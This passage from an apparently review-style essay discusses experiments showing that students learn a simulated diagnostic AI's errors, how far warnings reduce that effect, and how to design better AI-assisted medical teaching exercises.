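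Ong and colleagues suggest that the survey may have been more favourable because its students were supervised, or because they worked actively through cases while Teng's students read finished answers. Both explanations are reasonable, but the survey relied on students' own reports and did not test their diagnoses, so the two studies may differ because they measured different things. Students who were already keen and thoughtful may also have used the AI more.

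### Keeping the AI's mistakes

If trainees can keep what a good AI teaches them, they can presumably also keep its errors. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, tested this with 86 medical students and an invented disease. The students saw tissue samples, represented by squares of dark and light cells, and classified each one as positive or negative. For about half the students, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the rest, it was positive if most were light.

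Everyone first practised until they could apply their rule. Then 43 students classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, and another 43 did so without advice. The AI was right about 50 of the samples but wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. Finally, both groups classified 25 new samples without advice. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no correct answer.

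| Samples | Group that used the AI | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, errors during practice | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark, errors afterwards without AI | 26% | 1% |
| Equal numbers, answers that matched the AI's bias | 76% | 39% |

The students who had used the AI kept making its mistake when they worked without it, even though they knew the rule and the task was so easy that the controls hardly ever got it wrong. About three-quarters of the extra errors remained. The students did the second part right after the first, so we don't know how long the effect would have lasted.

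The students also made the error on samples they had not seen before, apparently because learning from the AI's labels had moved their own dividing line towards the AI's. For students whose rule was that mostly dark samples were positive, the AI called a sample positive if 40% or more of its cells were dark and negative if 30% or fewer were, so a sample with equal numbers of dark and light cells would clearly be positive.

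The AI gave no explanations, so the experiment shows that students can learn a false rule from diagnoses alone, but not whether explanations would have made this better or worse. A display that counted the cells would have exposed the error immediately, while a fluent paragraph about the "prominent dark cells" in the sample might have reinforced the false rule. The students also received no feedback on their answers during the main task, and many had no reason to notice that the AI was misleading them. Students who made more of these errors tended to rate the AI as more helpful and more accurate.

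Counting coloured cells is much simpler than reading an X-ray. Vicente and colleagues argue that if people follow a faulty AI in such a simple task, they would be at greater risk in a complex one. That seems likely, since an error is harder to spot when the right answer is less obvious. But a harder task might also make the AI's rule harder to learn, so less of the error would carry over.

### Whether a warning protects people

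Teachers could warn students that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this with the same kind of task. The first used 175 university students, and the other two recruited 198 and 243 adults online. None focused specifically on medical students.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. In the second and third, the warning was a more general one that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often participants made errors on the samples that the AI always got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

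| Experiment and message | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: general warning, never saw AI advice | 4% | 6% |

In every experiment, errors after the AI was removed were 9 to 14 points lower among people who had seen a warning, but the statistical evidence is less consistent. In the first experiment, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the practice with the AI. In the second, the warning had a clear overall effect. In the third, people who had seen no warning differed significantly afterwards from people who had never used the AI, while those who had seen one did not. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that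 the warning worked. But the more relevant comparison is between people with and without a warning, and that difference was not significant.

The experiments suggest that a warning probably reduces how much of the AI's error people keep. It doesn't reliably stop them from following wrong advice while they can see it. In the third experiment, people who were warned made errors about a third of the time with the AI, compared with 4% for people who worked alone. Warnings also had no clear effect on how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

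A general warning doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong. Most participants in the second and third experiments noticed that the AI made errors, and on average they estimated its error rate quite well. But they needed to know that the AI failed on samples with slightly more cells of one colour than the other, which they could have learned from being told the right answer each time.

### Designing a better exercise

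Unlike a doctor in a clinic, a teacher can choose old cases whose diagnosis is already known from surgery, a biopsy or later scans. Her students therefore need the AI only for an explanation that helps them recognise the condition next time.

A teacher could start by asking each student to write down a diagnosis before seeing anything from the AI, as Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee advise doctors to do. This matters especially for students, who relied on the AI more than doctors did in the dermatology experiment. It also shows the teacher what each student tends to miss. But it isn't enough by itself, since the residents with computer-aided detection read the X-rays first and still showed no measurable learning from the software.

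The student should then see the confirmed diagnosis, whether or not the AI agreed with it. In Vicente and colleagues' experiment, this would have corrected the AI's mistakes in 10 of the 60 samples. For the hip-fracture students, it would have corrected the HipGuide diagnoses that were wrong, about 9 in every 100.

An expert should check the explanations before students see them. HipGuide's heat maps missed the fracture in about 4% of cases, or two of the 50 fractures in a practice set, and a radiologist could have replaced those maps with hand-drawn outlines. Checking takes time, but each set needs to be checked only once, however many students use it. The expert should also check that each explanation shows why the sign favours the diagnosed disease over the likely alternatives, as in Mohr and colleagues' comparison of pneumonia and pleural effusion.

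Keeping some of the AI's wrong answers in the exercise may help students, as long as they find out afterwards which answers were wrong. They will use such systems once they are doctors, and the mistakes would let them practise overruling the AI. If the teacher removed every mistake, students might come to expect the AI to always be right.

To test such an exercise, researchers should give a control group the same cases and confirmed diagnoses without the explanations. They would also need more people than most of these trials had. If students' gains varied as much as in the hip-fracture trial, researchers would need about 66 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of four percentage points.

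Both groups should take the final test without AI, on new images and after at least a week. The test should include the kinds of case the AI gets wrong. In Vicente and colleagues' experiment, students who had practised with the faulty AI later made slightly fewer errors than the controls (about 0% against 2%) on all samples except those with 40% dark cells, which the AI had got wrong. If the test had left those samples out, researchers would have concluded that the AI was good for teaching.
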